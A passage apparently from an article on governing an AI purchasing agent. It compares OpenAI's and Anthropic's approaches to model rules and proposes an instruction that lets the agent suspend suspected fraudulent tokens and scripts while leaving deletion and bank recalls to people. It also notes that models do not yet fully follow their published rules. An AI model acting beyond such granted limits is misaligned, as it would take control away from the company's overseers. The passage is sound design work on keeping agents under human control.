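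Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A company that wants to know in advance whether an agent will suspend a supplier can probably plan more easily around a rule. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its published rules, the Model Spec (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so a company using an agent should also limit what the agent's credentials allow.

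### A rule for the purchasing agent

The company could give the agent this instruction before it starts work:

- If an official ownership record links a supplier to the employee who placed the order, the agent may suspend any token, vendor entry or script that it created for that supplier.
- It may not delete anything, and it must tell internal audit at once.
- Only internal audit can lift the suspension or make it permanent. If nobody has decided within 24 hours, the matter goes to the finance director.
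- The agent prepares every other compensation and waits for a person to approve it.

With this instruction, the agent could stop the script and block the token within a minute of discovering the fraud, without relying on the manager's authority. By the time the suspension reached the finance director, the token would have expired anyway.

It is harder to decide who should ask the bank to recall the $40,000. The request is urgent, which favors letting the agent make it. But if the supplier is honest, a freeze on its bank account could stop it from paying its staff, so H may be far more than $500. The company should probably leave that decision to a person, and let the agent telephone her instead of sending an email.
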